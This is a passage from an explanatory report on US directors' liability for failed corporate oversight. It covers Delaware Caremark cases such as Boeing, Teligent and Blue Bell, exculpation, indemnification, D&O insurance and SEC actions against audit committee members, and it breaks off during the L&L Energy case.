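Many of the warnings concerned business risk. Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic, for example, and its suppliers were sending defective parts that needed repair. Some warnings were too vague. The board knew that the FAA had opened compliance actions, but the funds had not shown that anyone told the directors what the actions were about. Others had nothing to do with missing bolts, such as reports of debris left inside planes and allegations of retaliation against staff who carried out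 inspections for the FAA. Zurn called the warnings "yellow flags" at most.

Her treatment of "stamping" is harder to accept. Boeing employees stamp a record to certify that they have completed a manufacturing step, and a false stamp can make an unsafe plane look airworthy. The Aerospace Safety Committee had heard about improper stamping throughout 2022. In 2023 a compliance report said the problem had held steady since 2021 and Boeing's efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. The directors knew about this compliance problem in the company's most important area.

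Zurn held that it was still not a red flag, because management was investigating the causes, retraining workers and changing its procedures. Her conclusion follows from the requirement of bad faith, since directors who receive progress reports on repairs have not obviously abandoned their duty. But it means a board can knowingly let a violation continue for years with little legal risk, provided somebody is working on it, so the ruling gives directors little reason to ask when the work will succeed.

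The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They compared the case to one about Massey Energy, a coal company whose directors had allegedly let the chief executive flout mine-safety laws to save money. Zurn rejected the comparison because production targets are business decisions and Boeing had repeatedly delayed its own when problems arose.

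Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Wachtell Lipton (2026) treats it as restating settled law, while Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see signs that it narrows liability. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, emphasize the value of detailed records that show an engaged board. They represented Boeing and its directors, but the two outcomes support them on this point, because the same judge considered the same manufacturer both times and the main difference was what the board had done.

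The ruling gives less support to a board that does the minimum. Boeing's committee had expert members and many reports with follow-up plans. A board that received a two-page summary twice a year could still cite the decision, but it would have much less evidence of oversight to show the judge.

### Two claims that survived

Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA sent the generic drug maker Teligent several letters about problems at its factories, including formal warnings. Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last one. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* describes how the administrator of the bankruptcy plan took over an existing shareholder suit and brought oversight claims against six former directors and officers.

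Unlike a shareholder, the administrator controlled the company's files, including its emails, so he did not need Section 220. Because he was suing for the company itself, he also did not have to prove demand futility. He only had to persuade the court that his claims were "reasonably conceivable", a much easier standard to meet.

In September 2025, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed that Teligent's directors had set up no reporting system. No committee oversaw compliance with FDA rules, although the company could not sell its products without complying. Management sometimes told the board about regulatory problems, but McCormick held that this was not a reporting system if managers could choose what to report.

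However, McCormick dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. They seemed uninformed to her, because although they had seen the FDA's letters, executives had played down the letters' importance. At one board meeting, the chief executive predicted that the findings would not affect future approvals from the factory.

The two claims are hard to prove together, because stronger evidence that nothing reached the board makes it harder to show that the directors ignored a warning. McCormick resolved this partly by looking at the executives. If they knew what the letters meant and kept it from the board, they had breached their own oversight duty, so she let the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer continue. She dismissed the oversight claim against the chief financial officer, whose job did not include FDA compliance.

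The remaining defendants then tried to end the case before trial, arguing that the administrator's own documents proved they had some reporting system. In her August 21 letter opinion in *Alfred T. Giuliano as Plan Administrator for VJGJ, Inc. v. Jason Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) refused to consider that argument without a trial because it depended on disputed facts. She let them seek an early ruling only on whether some of the claims came too late. Bad faith concerns a person's state of mind, which judges prefer to assess by hearing witnesses. The requirement to show bad faith, which defeats most shareholders at the start, can therefore make it difficult for directors to escape a claim that survives.

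A suit over sexual misconduct also survived dismissal, in January 2026. A shareholder of eXp World Holdings, a real estate brokerage, alleged that its founder had helped conceal rapes and sexual assaults by some of its most successful agents. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that the court found the shareholder had adequately alleged an oversight breach by both the directors and the chief executive, and calls sexual misconduct a rare basis for such a claim.

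How directors respond to misconduct matters a great deal in these cases. The Court of Chancery eventually dismissed the suit against the McDonald's board because the directors had tried to improve the company's culture. In December 2025, the court held in *Brola v. Lundgren* that harassment by an executive breaches that executive's duty to the company only if it relates to their corporate office. A claim that leaders covered up their agents' assaults fits that requirement far better than a claim about one manager's private behaviour.

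### What happens after a claim survives

Even after a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the company can regain control of it. The board does this by appointing a special litigation committee of independent directors, often people who joined after the events, to investigate the claims. The committee can pursue the claims, settle them or ask the court to dismiss them. If it seeks dismissal, the company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated properly, under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Zapata v. Maldonado*. The judge may refuse to end the case even if the company proves all three. A shareholder opposing dismissal looks for a committee member with ties to the defendants or a witness the committee didn't interview.

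Most surviving suits settle instead. Three settlements since 2019 stand out.

| Company | What the shareholders alleged | Settlement | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | The board had no system for overseeing airplane safety | $237.5 million | The directors' insurers |
| Cencora | Directors turned a blind eye to suspiciously large opioid shipments | $111 million | Probably insurers; Bloomberg Government names no payer |
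| Meta | Leaders shielded Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal | $190 million | Probably insurers; Bloomberg Government names no payer |

Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have funded many other settlements of this kind, so they are the most likely source of the Cencora and Meta money. The sums show that an oversight claim can be expensive, but they are poor evidence that directors lost any money themselves. They are also a poor guide to whether the directors were at fault, because settling spares both sides the risk of a trial.

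Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, and the case settled on the second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*.

A director can't estimate the odds of a suit succeeding from these cases, because lawyers write about surprising rulings and large settlements and much less about routine dismissals. Many potential suits also never reach court, because the records contain nothing useful.

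### The Blue Bell trial

The Blue Bell litigation went further than any earlier oversight case. After the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019, the company appointed a special litigation committee, which surprised observers by deciding to pursue the claims against the directors and officers itself. In 2024 the committee returned the case to the estate of the plaintiff, Marchand, who had died two years earlier.

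The company's own committee had thought the claims worth pursuing, which probably strengthened the estate's position, since directors who defend a derivative suit usually have the company on their side. Blue Bell nevertheless argued in 2025 that a $60 million settlement of a separate lawsuit about the outbreak had already released the claims. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that argument on December 10. *Del. Court Keeps Alive Board Liability Claims In Blue Bell Suit* (Montgomery, 2025) notes that Cook questioned why nobody had pressed the argument for five years. The defendants went to trial without the insurance that often pays for a settlement.

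The trial opened on February 24, 2026. Marchand's estate now had to prove his claims that the officers had disregarded the danger of contamination and that the directors had failed in bad faith to oversee food safety.

Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports from the plants. He also described staff and production meetings twice a week and monthly board meetings with detailed minutes. This testimony could help the directors show that they had some kind of reporting system, but it could also hurt them, because any director who saw the inspection reports would have to explain what he did about them.

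The most damaging testimony came from Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak. He had begun testing finished products after the US Army, an important customer, complained about sanitation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Kollman said the company found signs of possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that Kruse stopped further testing and let the products go on sale. If true, this is strong evidence against Kruse, but much weaker evidence against an outside director unless somebody told the board.

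Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) describes Cook pressing Blue Bell's senior leaders on what they knew about the risk, when they knew it and what they did.

The trial resumed in late March for expert witnesses and finished that week. An analyst wrote shortly afterwards in Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) that the directors would very probably win because bad faith is so hard to prove, but that their testimony about the company's reporting system had "raised the court's eyebrows". Before the trial, Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Government that a finding of liability would probably reflect "absolutely horrendous conduct".

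Cook does not appear to have ruled by December 4, 2026. His decision should show what evidence is enough to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. No court has had to decide that after a full trial in an oversight case. Even a ruling for the directors could help later plaintiffs if he explained what evidence was missing.

### Texas and Nevada

A company that finds Delaware's rules too strict can reincorporate in another state. Nevada and Texas have tried to attract such companies by offering directors more protection.

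Under Nevada's corporate statute, a shareholder seeking damages from a director must first overcome a presumption that the director acted in good faith, then prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also presumes good faith by statute and, according to Bloomberg Government, requires proof of one of the same three kinds of wrongdoing. A 2025 Texas law also lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock, up to 3 percent. At a company worth $100 billion, that threshold could be as high as $3 billion.

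These rules would make a case like Blue Bell's harder to bring, because the shareholder would have to argue that doing nothing was itself intentional misconduct. The difference matters less to directors who knew about a crime and let it continue, because they could be liable in all three states.

Delaware's courts have made it easier for companies to leave. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), minority shareholders challenged TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, arguing that the directors and the controlling shareholder, Gregory Maffei, would gain personally from Nevada's weaker liability rules. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because, as Manwaring and colleagues explain, protection against unspecified future lawsuits was too speculative a benefit to create a conflict of interest. The court distinguished this from a move that would defeat an existing claim, so directors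 may find it harder to escape an oversight suit by moving the company after the suit has begun.

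## Who pays the bill: exculpation, indemnification and insurance

A director who loses a motion to dismiss may still pay nothing. The company's charter may already have eliminated any liability for carelessness. For other claims, the company can usually pay the director's lawyers and sometimes the settlement or judgment too, and an insurer can cover much of what the company can't.

### Exculpation: no damages for carelessness

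In 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the General Corporation Law. It authorizes the charter provisions that protect directors from damages for carelessness, which lawyers call exculpation clauses. Under the Delaware Code, such a clause cannot protect a director from damages for:

- breaching the duty of loyalty
- acting in bad faith, committing intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law
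- approving an unlawful dividend or share buyback
- making an improper personal profit from a transaction.

That leaves the duty of care, so the clause covers gross negligence as well as ordinary mistakes.

An exculpation clause can end the case against directors early even when a judge finds it reasonable to infer that they supervised someone badly. Shareholders of Presidio, a company sold in 2019, alleged that its financial adviser had tipped off the winning bidder about a rival's offer. Skadden's *Insights* (2021) reports that Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found it reasonable to infer that the directors had breached their duty of care by failing to oversee the adviser actively. He still dismissed the claims against them because the company's charter had an exculpation clause. The claims against the chief executive, the adviser and the buyer continued.

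Courts also apply the clause to each director separately. In August 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will considered a suit over the sale of Whole Earth Brands. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Declines To Apply Section 144 Safe Harbors*, she accepted at that early stage that the board had acted with gross negligence, but dismissed all but two defendants because the shareholders had not alleged disloyalty by each of the others. Two months earlier, Chancellor McCormick had dismissed a suit against a biotech company's directors, partly because the shareholder had not alleged facts suggesting bad faith by each director, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026). If the chair of a safety committee reads a warning and hides it, the other members are not in bad faith merely because they serve on the same committee.

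Exculpation applies only to damages owed to the company or its shareholders for a breach of fiduciary duty, so it does not stop a regulator from seeking a penalty or an investor from suing under federal securities law. An exculpation clause adopted after a disaster does not cancel liability for what the directors have already done.

The clause also does not prevent shareholders from investigating. When a pension fund asked to inspect AmerisourceBergen's records on opioids, the company answered that its charter barred damages for carelessness and that the fund had no evidence of anything worse. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defence in 2020, because a shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing does not have to show that a later suit would succeed. The oversight case that settled for $111 million involved the same company, since renamed Cencora.

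Since 2022, a charter can also protect senior officers, but not in a derivative suit. An officer who carelessly lets a safety problem grow can therefore owe the company damages, even though a director who was equally careless would not.

### Advancement: paying the lawyers first

A director needs money for lawyers long before anyone decides whether the director acted in good faith. Section 145 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the company pay these bills as they arrive, a practice called advancement. A current director must first promise to repay the money if the company is later found not to have been entitled to cover it. The statute does not require the director to put up security or show an ability to repay.

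Advancement is optional under the statute, but a company can make it a right in its charter, its bylaws or a contract with the director. The company generally can't take away a right granted in its charter or bylaws after the events behind a lawsuit have occurred, unless the charter or bylaws already allowed it to. This protects a former director whose old colleagues would rather save the money. If the company refuses to pay, the Court of Chancery can decide the dispute in a quick, separate proceeding.

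Advancement is valuable in an oversight case because a director accused of bad faith can still receive help with legal bills through years of discovery and a trial. The question of repayment comes up only at the end.

The statute requires the company to cover a director's legal costs when the director succeeds "on the merits or otherwise", which includes winning because the shareholder failed to show demand futility. In other cases, indemnification requires a determination that the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's interests. For a current director, the directors who are not parties to the suit, or a committee of them, can make this determination. If the suit names the whole board, as oversight suits often do, an independent lawyer or the shareholders must decide.

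### Why derivative suits are different

Indemnification is the company's payment of a director's legal costs, settlement or judgment. The statute treats investor suits and derivative suits differently. This is what a company may pay for a director who acted in good faith:

| | Investor suit | Derivative suit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, but only with a court's approval if the director is held liable |
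| Settlement | Yes | No |
| Judgment | Yes | No |

Indemnification would be circular in a derivative suit, because the directors pay the company. If they owed it $10 million and it reimbursed them, the company would be paying itself, and only the lawyers would benefit. In an investor suit, the money goes to people outside the company, so indemnification does not cancel the payment. It moves the cost from the directors to the current shareholders, who may include some of the investors who sued.

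A company can often pay a director's settlement of an investor suit without a court having decided what the director knew, because settling doesn't by itself create a presumption of bad faith. It is harder for the company to cover a judgment against the director. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long regarded indemnification for liability under the Securities Act as contrary to public policy, and no company can indemnify a director whom a court has found to have acted in bad faith.

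Exculpation removes claims of carelessness, so the oversight claims that survive against directors mostly allege bad faith. A director who loses such a claim can't get indemnification either. Deeken (2024), in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors*, calls this a "potential gaping hole" in directors' protection and says it gives shareholders' lawyers a reason to allege disloyalty rather than carelessness, although disloyalty is harder to prove.

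Directors have a gap in their protection against personal liability. It is widest after a judgment, but judgments are rare. Directors rely on insurance to cover derivative settlements, which the company can't pay.

### The three sides of a D&O policy

Section 145 lets a company buy insurance for its directors against any liability they incur in that role, "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify" them. The company can therefore pay an insurer to cover costs that it is not allowed to cover itself. When the insurer funds a derivative settlement, the company receives the insurer's money, though it has paid the premiums.

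A typical policy at a listed company has three parts, which the industry calls sides:

- **Side A** pays directors and officers directly when the company can't indemnify them. Cooley's *Delaware Expands Use of Directors and Officers Captive Insurance* (2022) defines it by cases in which the law or the company's own documents forbid indemnification. It usually also applies when the company is insolvent.
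- **Side B** reimburses the company for indemnifying its directors and officers.
- **Side C** covers the company's own liability, which at a listed company usually means securities claims.

The limit is the most the insurer will pay. All three sides often share one limit, and legal costs normally count towards it, so a long defence leaves less for a settlement. A securities claim against the company can also use up money that the directors will later need. Some companies buy extra cover for Side A alone, because the company can't draw on it for its own claims.

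The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, like the deductible on a car policy. It usually applies to Sides B and C but not to Side A, so a typical policy doesn't make an independent director pay the first few thousand dollars of a claim.

D&O policies normally cover claims first made during the policy period, whenever the underlying events took place. Jack Marchand sued in 2017 over an outbreak that came to light in 2015, so the relevant policy would ordinarily be the one in force in 2017. An insurer writing that policy would have known about the outbreak and could have charged more or excluded related claims.

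Who pays can depend on the exact wording of the insurance policy. After an investment firm's affiliate bought Solera in 2016, some shareholders asked a court to determine the fair value of their shares, and Solera wanted its insurers to cover interest and expenses from that case. Skadden notes that the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2020 that the case was not a "Securities Claim" under the policy, because the policy required a "violation" and a dispute over fair value does not involve one.

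### Fraud, bad faith and the final adjudication

D&O policies exclude a director's deliberate fraud, and usually also deliberate crimes and profits to which the director had no right. These conduct exclusions normally apply only after a court has established the misconduct in a final adjudication, a decision that can no longer be appealed.

The delay matters because almost every serious complaint against a director alleges deliberate wrongdoing. If an allegation were enough to trigger the exclusion, the insurer could stop paying as soon as the suit began, and innocent directors would have to fund their own defence. Many policies also require the adjudication to come from the lawsuit against the director, so the insurer can't settle that lawsuit and then bring another to prove that the director committed fraud.

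A judgment for breach of the oversight duty may or may not trigger the usual exclusions. It would establish that the director knowingly neglected a duty, but the director might not have lied, committed a crime or profited from the neglect. If the policy excludes knowing violations of law, the insurer could argue that the exclusion covers a knowing breach of fiduciary duty. The director could reply that ignoring a safety report is different from breaking a law. Deeken warns that some policies expressly exclude bad faith or breaches of loyalty, which settles the question against the director.

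Delaware law allows insurance even for fraud. David Murdock, the chief executive of Dole Food, owned 40 percent of the company when he took it private in November 2013. After a trial, the Court of Chancery held that he and another senior executive had breached their duty of loyalty and "engaged in fraud", partly by deliberately lowering the share price before the deal. Dole's insurers then asked a court to rule that they did not have to fund a settlement.

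The insurers argued that California law governed the policies because the parties had negotiated them in California, where Dole had its headquarters. California forbids insurance for wilful acts. Every insurer except RSUI Indemnity settled, and in March 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against RSUI in *RSUI Indemnity Company v. Murdock*.

The court held that Delaware law applied because the policy insured the honesty of people running a Delaware company. It then found that no Delaware public policy against insuring fraud was strong enough to override the contract, partly because section 145 allows insurance "against any liability". Skadden reports that RSUI had to pay its $10 million limit and about $2.3 million in interest.

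The decision leaves insurers free to exclude fraud in their contracts. But an exclusion that applies only after a final adjudication is of little use if the parties settle first, as they did at Dole after the judge had found fraud. If a Delaware company can insure a director against liability for fraud, it can presumably also insure one against liability for knowingly failing to oversee safety.

### Insurance from the company's own insurer

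Skadden's *Delaware General Corporation Law Amended To Authorize Use of Captive Insurance* (2022) describes how some companies considered captives because they could not buy enough D&O cover, or could buy it only at a prohibitive price. A captive is an insurance company "directly or indirectly owned" or controlled by the company it insures (Delaware General Assembly, *SB203*, 2022).

The main legal obstacle to using a captive was Side A cover, which pays for directors' losses that the company cannot indemnify. Delaware law allowed insurance for these losses, but Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors* (2022) explains that the law did not specify whether a captive counted as insurance. If a company's captive paid a derivative settlement, the company would in effect be indemnifying its directors for that settlement, which section 145 otherwise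 forbids.

Delaware's governor signed a bill on February 7, 2022, that allows captives to provide this cover, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Delaware amends corporation law to allow captive insurers to provide D&O insurance* (2022). The bill sets conditions:

- The policy must exclude illegal personal profits, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law, once a final adjudication in the original lawsuit establishes them. There is an exception for losses that the company may indemnify.
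- For a claim against a current director or officer, an independent claims administrator must approve payment, or one of the groups that can approve indemnification.
- If the captive will help pay a derivative settlement, the company must say so in any notice of the settlement it has to give shareholders.

One director's misconduct does not trigger the exclusion for another, so an independent director who did not know about a chief executive's fraud would still be covered.

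These conditions do not remove the circularity. If a company puts $50 million into a captive, and the captive spends it settling a derivative suit, the money returns to the company, minus fees, and the directors pay nothing. Shareholders learn where the money came from, but the suit has added nothing to the company's funds.

Cost may matter more than the legal conditions. Woodruff Sawyer's *Delaware Legislature Blesses Captive* (2022) points out that D&O losses are unpredictable and can be very large, so a captive probably needs substantial capital. A company may find ordinary insurance cheaper, even in an expensive market.

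### A $100 million claim and $60 million of cover

The next example uses invented figures to show who pays under these rules. A company's directors face a claim for $100 million and eventually settle for the full amount, with no finding that any of them acted in bad faith. The assumptions are:

- legal costs: $10 million
- D&O insurance: a single limit of $60 million, which also covers legal costs
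- retention: $2 million under Side B and nothing under Side A
- solvent company: it pays whatever the law allows, and in the derivative suit it covers the lawyers itself and leaves the whole policy for the settlement
- insolvent company: it pays nothing.

| | Insurer pays | Company pays | Directors owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit, solvent company | $60 million | $10 million | $40 million |
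| Derivative claim, insolvent company | $60 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Investor suit, solvent company | $60 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Investor suit, insolvent company | $60 million | $0 | $50 million |

In the derivative suit against the solvent company's directors, the company can pay the lawyers, but the law forbids it to pay the settlement, however much money it has. Side A insurance contributes $60 million, and the directors owe the other $40 million themselves.

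If the company is insolvent, a bankruptcy trustee will probably bring the claim, and the insurance policy has to cover legal fees as well as the settlement. If the policy limit is $60 million and legal fees are $10 million, $50 million remains for a $100 million settlement, and the directors owe the other $50 million.

In the investor suit, the solvent company can pay the full $110 million for the settlement and the lawyers. It then recovers $60 million under Side B and bears the remaining $50 million, which includes the $2 million retention. The directors owe nothing.

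The insolvent company in the investor suit can't indemnify its directors. Side A pays instead, and the directors again owe $50 million. If the insurer had already spent $20 million on a claim against the company under Side C, only $40 million of the policy would remain and the directors would owe $70 million.

If the case instead ended in a final judgment for $100 million and a finding of bad faith, the directors would owe the same amount in all four cases, because even a solvent company could not indemnify them and they would have to repay any legal costs it had advanced. They would owe $50 million if the insurer still paid its full limit, or $110 million if an exclusion applied to all of them and the insurer paid nothing.

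Directors rarely agree to settle for much more than the available insurance. They want to settle for less because of the large sums in the last column. Recorded out-of-pocket payments by outside directors are very rare.

### Why both sides settle before judgment

Suppose the shareholder in the derivative suit offers to settle for $60 million instead of $100 million. If the directors accept, the solvent company pays the lawyers, the insurer pays the settlement and the directors pay nothing. A trial might clear them, but a finding of bad faith could leave them owing as much as $110 million. Even a director who expects to win therefore has good reason to settle.

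The shareholder also has reason to accept. Suppose the directors' assets that a creditor could take are worth only $15 million in total. If the shareholder wins a $100 million judgment for bad faith and the conduct exclusion applies, the company collects $15 million, compared with $60 million if the case settles. The shareholder's lawyers usually get paid only out of what they recover, so they also care more about how much they can collect than about the size of the judgment.

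This problem gets worse for the shareholder as the evidence of bad faith gets stronger. A shareholder with an email proving that the directors deliberately ignored a danger would like to use it to get a higher settlement, but using it at trial might end the insurance coverage that would pay the claim. Directors who know about such an email have the most to gain from settling before a judge rules on it.

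The insurer also has reasons to settle, even though a final judgment of bad faith might trigger an exclusion that frees it from paying. It can't be sure that an oversight judgment would trigger the exclusion, especially for every director. A trial also adds legal costs, which the insurer may have to pay. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably rejects a settlement within the policy limit risks having to pay the whole judgment, even the part above the limit. Companies might also avoid an insurer known for abandoning directors.

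The policy limit therefore influences the size of a settlement, so a large settlement can reflect generous insurance as well as serious wrongdoing. With $60 million of cover, a claimant has little reason to hold out for $100 million from the directors, even if the company lost that much. If the company had bought $90 million of cover, the same conduct might well have produced a larger settlement and still cost the directors nothing.

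### Blue Bell's missing insurance

Blue Bell's directors reportedly had no D&O cover when they went to trial in 2026, which Bloomberg Law treats as a warning about "skimpy insurance". With no insurer to contribute, they would have had to fund a settlement themselves or find someone else to pay. That makes a trial more attractive, though they may also have expected to win.

Blue Bell asked its general liability insurers to cover Marchand's suit against its directors and officers. General liability policies protect a business against claims for injuries and property damage that it causes by accident. The insurers asked a federal court in Texas to rule that they owed nothing.

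The trial court agreed with the insurers, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed in July 2023. Simpson Thacher's *Fifth Circuit Rules That General Liability Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2023) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. The trial court had held that directors accused of breaching their duties were not acting as directors, so the policies did not insure them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed on this point, because the ice cream company's directors were still acting as directors even if they ran it badly.

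But it found two other reasons to deny cover. The policies covered an "occurrence", meaning an accident, but Marchand alleged that Blue Bell's leaders knew about the contamination risk and disregarded it. The policies also covered only damages claimed because of bodily injury. Marchand wanted compensation for the company's financial losses, and the people who had fallen ill would get none of it.

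The first reason would be an obstacle to coverage in almost any oversight case. A shareholder has to allege that directors knowingly neglected their duty, and a policy limited to accidents will rarely cover that allegation. A complaint that survives a motion to dismiss is therefore likely to fall outside the company's general liability insurance.

The Fifth Circuit interpreted insurance contracts under Texas law and compared their wording with Marchand's allegations. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling did not concern a D&O policy. Deeken thinks such a policy might have covered the claim, depending on its wording.

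It is unclear why Blue Bell had no usable D&O cover. In *Insurance Insights From 5th Circ. Blue Bell Coverage Ruling*, Fehling and Coffey (2023) speculate that a company in its position might never have bought a policy, had one that did not apply, or used up its cover on other claims. The last explanation would fit with the $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020, mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025), only if D&O insurers had helped to pay it.

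The directors' exposure depends mainly on how Vice Chancellor Cook rules. If they win, Delaware law requires Blue Bell to cover their legal costs. If he finds that they acted in bad faith, no exculpation clause can protect them from damages, and Blue Bell can't indemnify them for a judgment in a derivative suit. They would also have to repay any legal costs the company advanced. Blue Bell probably advanced some, since Fehling and Coffey report that it wanted its insurers to cover the cost of defending the suit.

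Even then, the directors might not pay the full judgment. They could appeal, or settle for less while an appeal was pending. They might have personal insurance. A wealthy shareholder might also pay for them, as the acquirer's family did for most of the Trans Union directors' uninsured liability after *Van Gorkom*. Without D&O cover, though, nobody has an obvious contractual duty to pay the damages for them.

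## SEC actions against audit committee members

The SEC avoids most of the obstacles that stop shareholder suits. It doesn't have to plead demand futility or prove that anyone lost money, and exculpation clauses don't protect directors against it. It can also subpoena emails and question witnesses before it files a case. Even so, it has charged few independent directors. In each of the five best-known cases, which involve seven audit committee members in total, the SEC alleged that the directors had received specific warnings about their managers and had kept quiet or done almost nothing.

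### What the SEC can charge

Federal securities law does not make poor oversight an offence in itself. The SEC has to connect the director to something more specific, usually a false statement to investors, a lie to the auditor or a company's false records. The main charges require different states of mind:

| Charge | What the SEC must show about the director |
|---|---|
| Fraud (section 10(b) of the 1934 Act) | Intent to deceive, or recklessness |
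| Fraud in selling securities (section 17(a) of the 1933 Act) | Intent or recklessness for one kind of violation; carelessness for the other two |
| A misleading proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes | Carelessness, in many courts |
| Misleading the company's auditor | A false or misleading statement; courts have not settled whether it must be deliberate |
| Aiding and abetting the company's violation | Substantial help, given knowingly or recklessly |
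| Causing the company's violation | The director knew or should have known that an act or omission would contribute to it |

Recklessness means much more than carelessness. Most courts find it only when the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that the director must have been aware of it.

Signing a false filing makes several of these charges easier to prove, although it is not a separate charge. A majority of the board must sign the annual report (Form 10-K), and directors who sign it take some responsibility for its contents.

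If the SEC wins or the director settles, a court can:

- forbid the director to break the same laws again, by an injunction
- impose a civil penalty, which is a fine
- order the director to repay profits from the violation with interest, which lawyers call disgorgement
- bar the director from serving as an officer or director of any public company, for a few years or for life.

The SEC can also act without a court. In its own administrative proceedings, it can issue a cease-and-desist order, which works much like an injunction.

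These charges are a poor fit for ordinary inattention. Suppose the brake maker whose audit committee read only an average failure rate tells investors in its annual report that all its parts meet the federal standard. The report is false and the directors signed it, but a fraud charge would probably fail because they believed it and an average of 0.8 percent would not have made the danger obvious. The SEC could try to show that they "should have known", but it would then have to persuade a judge that any reasonable director would have asked for the figures line by line. If the company had published nothing misleading about its brakes, the SEC would probably have no case, even if many people had died.

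### A report that left out the problems

InfoGroup, a company in Omaha, sold marketing databases. According to the SEC's complaint, its chief executive, Vinod Gupta, took about $9.5 million in undisclosed benefits between 2003 and 2007, including the use of jets, a yacht and several homes.

In January 2005 the audit committee reviewed a list of payments to businesses that Gupta controlled. One business had received over $1.5 million, partly for the yacht and houses. The board asked the committee's chair, Vasant Raval, to investigate before the company filed its annual report in March. He reported back within two weeks and described his work as an "in-depth investigation". The SEC alleged that he did not tell the board that some payments lacked proper paperwork or that he had not adequately investigated the expenses.

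The head of internal audit had also sent a list of payments that she doubted were for business only to Raval. He promised to raise them with Gupta but didn't. That summer her successor brought him spreadsheets and told him that the company should have disclosed Gupta's personal flights to shareholders. In July 2006 the company's lawyers warned him too.

Raval signed the annual reports for 2004 to 2006. The SEC charged him with fraud, soliciting votes through misleading proxy statements and aiding the company's violations. It did not allege that he had made any money from Gupta's expenses. In its complaint, the SEC said he could have investigated further, hired outside lawyers or others to do so, or taken the facts to the board, the auditor or the company's lawyers. Other people had already brought him the evidence, so he could have taken any of these steps without detecting the fraud himself.

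Morgan Lewis' *SEC Brings Unusual Case Against Outside Director for Public Company's Disclosure Violations* (2010) notes that the SEC had long claimed the power to charge outside directors over a company's disclosures but had very rarely used it before this case. Jones Day's *SEC Targets Independent Director for Failing to Investigate CEO* suggests that the case might begin a period of closer scrutiny.

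### Two years of warnings at DHB

DHB Industries supplied body armour to the US military. Its accounts overstated its inventory, and its chief executive, David Brooks, diverted at least $10 million through a supplier that his wife ostensibly ran. In its complaint against the audit committee's three members, the SEC (2011) listed warnings from almost everyone whose job was to check the company:

- In August 2003 the auditor resigned, reporting that DHB had no process to ensure that its inventory figures were accurate.
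- In January 2004 a law firm that had reviewed the supplier relationship resigned and cast doubt on its own report, because DHB had withheld information from it.
- In March 2004 the next auditor told the committee that the inventory system was inadequate. Soon afterwards it asked for a new financial expert on the committee.
- In February 2005 the committee learned that DHB's controller, a senior accountant, believed that the inventory was overvalued by $12 million to $15 million.
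- In March 2005 the auditor concluded that the audit committee was itself a material weakness in the company's controls.

The committee's chair, Jerome Krantz, called the supplier arrangement a "smelly fish", but he and the other members, Cary Chasin and Gary Nadelman, let Brooks control both investigations of it. When the auditor asked what they had done about the controller's allegation, they said they were relying on the auditor to do more checking. The auditor told them that investigating was their job. None of them contacted the controller, whom Brooks had fired.

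The SEC called their conduct wilful blindness and charged all three DHB directors with fraud. It also charged Nadelman with misleading the auditors and falsifying records. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to punishing directors for passive oversight. But all three had also signed false annual reports, and the SEC alleged that they made substantial sums by selling DHB securities.

DHB's audit committee members were also independent mostly in name, as they were friends and neighbours of Brooks. Krantz was his insurance agent and earned at least $48,000 a year in commissions from him and the company, well below the $120,000 at which the NYSE's present rules automatically disqualify a director from being considered independent. Chasin had left DHB's payroll only about two and a half years before he joined its board, which would disqualify him under the same rules.

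### Directors who kept the evidence to themselves

The other three cases involve concealment. L&L Energy, a Seattle-based coal company, named a woman in its filings as acting chief financial officer although she had turned the job down. When she found out in May 2009, she emailed Shirley Kiang, the audit committee chair, and asked her to investigate.

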